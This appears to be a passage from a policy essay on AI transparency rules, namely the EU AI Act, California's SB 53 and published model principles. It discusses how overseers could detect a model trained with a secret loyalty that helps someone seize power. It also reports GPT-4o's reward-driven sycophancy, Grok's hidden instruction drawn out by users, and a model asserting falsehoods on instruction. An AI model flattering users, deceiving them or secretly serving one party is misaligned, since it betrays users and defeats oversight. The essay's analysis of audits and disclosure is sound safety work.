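The EU does require every developer to publish a summary of the training data. In its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google (2026) also reports that Gemini 3 Pro isn't a modification of an earlier model and that later members of the family build on it. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades such summaries. AIAL's *Gemma 4* gives Google a C for its Gemma 4 summary, mainly because the summary is too general. It also notes that the summary differs only minimally from the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemma 4's weights are public, while Google keeps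 Gemini 3 Pro on its own machines. An analyst who compared the two summaries would not learn why Google built both models.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and has extra requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. When a covered developer releases a new model, it must publish the model's intended uses, the general restrictions on its use, the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces. The larger developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must separately publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous. Developers can publish the required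 information about each model in a system card.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Because every covered developer has to consider these dangers, readers can't learn anything about a developer's plans from seeing them in its report.

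SB 53 does not require developers to disclose architecture, training data or training methods. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to summarize their training data, including how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose.

| Information | Anyone, under SB 53 | Companies building on the model in the EU | EU regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What training optimises for | No | No | Yes |
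| Architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods | No | No | Yes |
| Tests for catastrophic risks | Summaries, from large developers | No | Yes, for models with systemic risk |

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years.

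These explanations help an overseer, but they also inform everyone else. If a developer cites public safety for cutting part of its biology results, readers learn that the missing passage was probably dangerous. If it cites trade secrets, they will suspect an ordinary commercial reason. The law lets a developer be vaguer when a precise explanation would reveal too much, although a careful reader may notice the vagueness.

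SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the larger group. The rule wouldn't obviously apply to a developer that misdescribed what its training rewarded, if the statement was unrelated to catastrophic risk.

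### Secret loyalties and published principles

Some advocates of openness want to know whom a model serves, which neither "intended uses" nor a list of tests reveals. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refused. AI systems that replaced those people might obey whoever controlled them.

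Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about secret loyalties. For example, a military AI system might appear to follow the law while secretly serving the head of the company that built it. Since AI systems help build their successors, a loyalty in one model could spread to later ones. The proposed remedies include published rules for how models behave, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of information about what models can do and how developers use their computing power.

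Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related proposal in Time in October 2024. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both wanted developers to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and to tell the public when a model under development reaches a major new capability. News of a new capability would be more useful to rivals than a list of principles, which would give them much less reason to change their plans. News of a result also seems to have been the valuable part of the o1 announcement.

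OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic published the current form of Claude's constitution in January 2026. The Model Spec rules out hidden aims such as earning revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Outsiders can test whether a model follows these rules. If a model recommended OpenAI's products at every opportunity, or helped a user pretending to be an Anthropic executive rig an election, its developer couldn't claim to have intended that behavior.

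This kind of checking has already worked for a smaller problem. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users absurdly. The Model Spec prohibited sycophancy, so critics could point to a clear violation, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. This disclosure about method showed that training had been rewarding behaviour the published purpose forbade, which the Model Spec alone could not have shown.

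A published standard also makes a developer's test results easier to interpret. Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5.1 judges the harm to be low, it follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false more often than other recent Claude models do. Under the constitution, Claude should avoid even white lies, so this counts as a failure. A reader without the constitution might take it for deliberate flexibility.

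In February 2025 users also got xAI's chatbot, Grok 3, to reveal an undisclosed standing instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. That May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and started to publish Grok's instructions. Users could find the February instruction because it was text that the model could repeat. A loyalty that came from training would have been much harder to find, and publishing the instructions wouldn't expose it.

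### Statements that are false or too vague

A developer that wanted a secretly loyal model would leave the loyalty out of its constitution. If honest and dishonest developers publish equally admirable constitutions, reading one gives no evidence about whether a secret loyalty exists. This seems to me a decisive objection to treating a constitution as evidence of good intentions, but not to requiring one. A large developer has many employees who see the training data and rewards. Once the stated purpose is public, any of them can notice if the real one is different, so hiding it would require more people to take part in a lie. SB 53 also protects some employees who report serious dangers.

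The documents also leave gaps. Anthropic's constitution covers the Claude models it offers for general use, and the company acknowledges training some specialised models that don't fully fit the text. OpenAI says the public Model Spec may not include every detail but is consistent overall with how the company intends its models to behave. Davidson and colleagues worry most about models for armies and governments, and a developer is likely to treat many of those as special cases.

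Even an honest document may be too general to settle what a model should do. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by Jifan Zhang and colleagues, tested 12 leading models in situations where two reasonable principles conflicted, such as being fair and helping a business make money. In more than 70,000 cases, the models responded in substantially different ways. When OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another, they were much more likely to break the Model Spec. Three other models judged compliance, and they agreed with each other only moderately. When judges interpret a standard differently, they can still use it to catch flagrant violations, such as GPT-4o's flattery, but they can't use it to show reliably that a developer has trained for a subtle bias.

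A more detailed specification would be easier to test but would also reveal more about method, as the K2 Team's disclosure of its reward for admitting ignorance did. A precise rule about which chemistry questions to refuse would help someone trying to misuse the model word a question to fall just outside the rule. Claude's constitution is training material, so publishing it gave rivals a text to train on as well as an account of Anthropic's aims.

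OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to consider this a great loss. Both let anyone copy their documents freely but keep their models' architecture secret. They may have expected the gain in reputation to outweigh any help to competitors. Still, neither company would probably give away a document that it thought would let a rival catch up.

### Checking a stated purpose in confidence

An overseer can deal with both problems by checking the stated purpose against the training data and rewards, without making the data or rewards public. In Anthropic's auditing game, the three teams with access to the training data found the hidden objective. If one model in ten had a secret loyalty, and auditors could find 60 per cent of such loyalties without raising false alarms, a clean audit would lower the chance that a model had one from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

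The 400 words on training in the EU's form couldn't support an audit like this. But the Act lets the Commission ask for more information and fine a developer that gives misleading answers. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model and request access to its source code. California gives its officials no comparable routine access. Large developers there must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous capability, but they are unlikely to reveal a loyalty that a developer's leaders want to hide, because the developer writes them.

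The EU has the least power over the systems in which a secret loyalty would do the most damage. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and its rules for general-purpose models often don't cover a model that a company uses only for internal work. Somebody else would have to audit those, and an auditor who answers only to the head of the company or government that ordered the model would be of little use, because that may be the person the model secretly serves.
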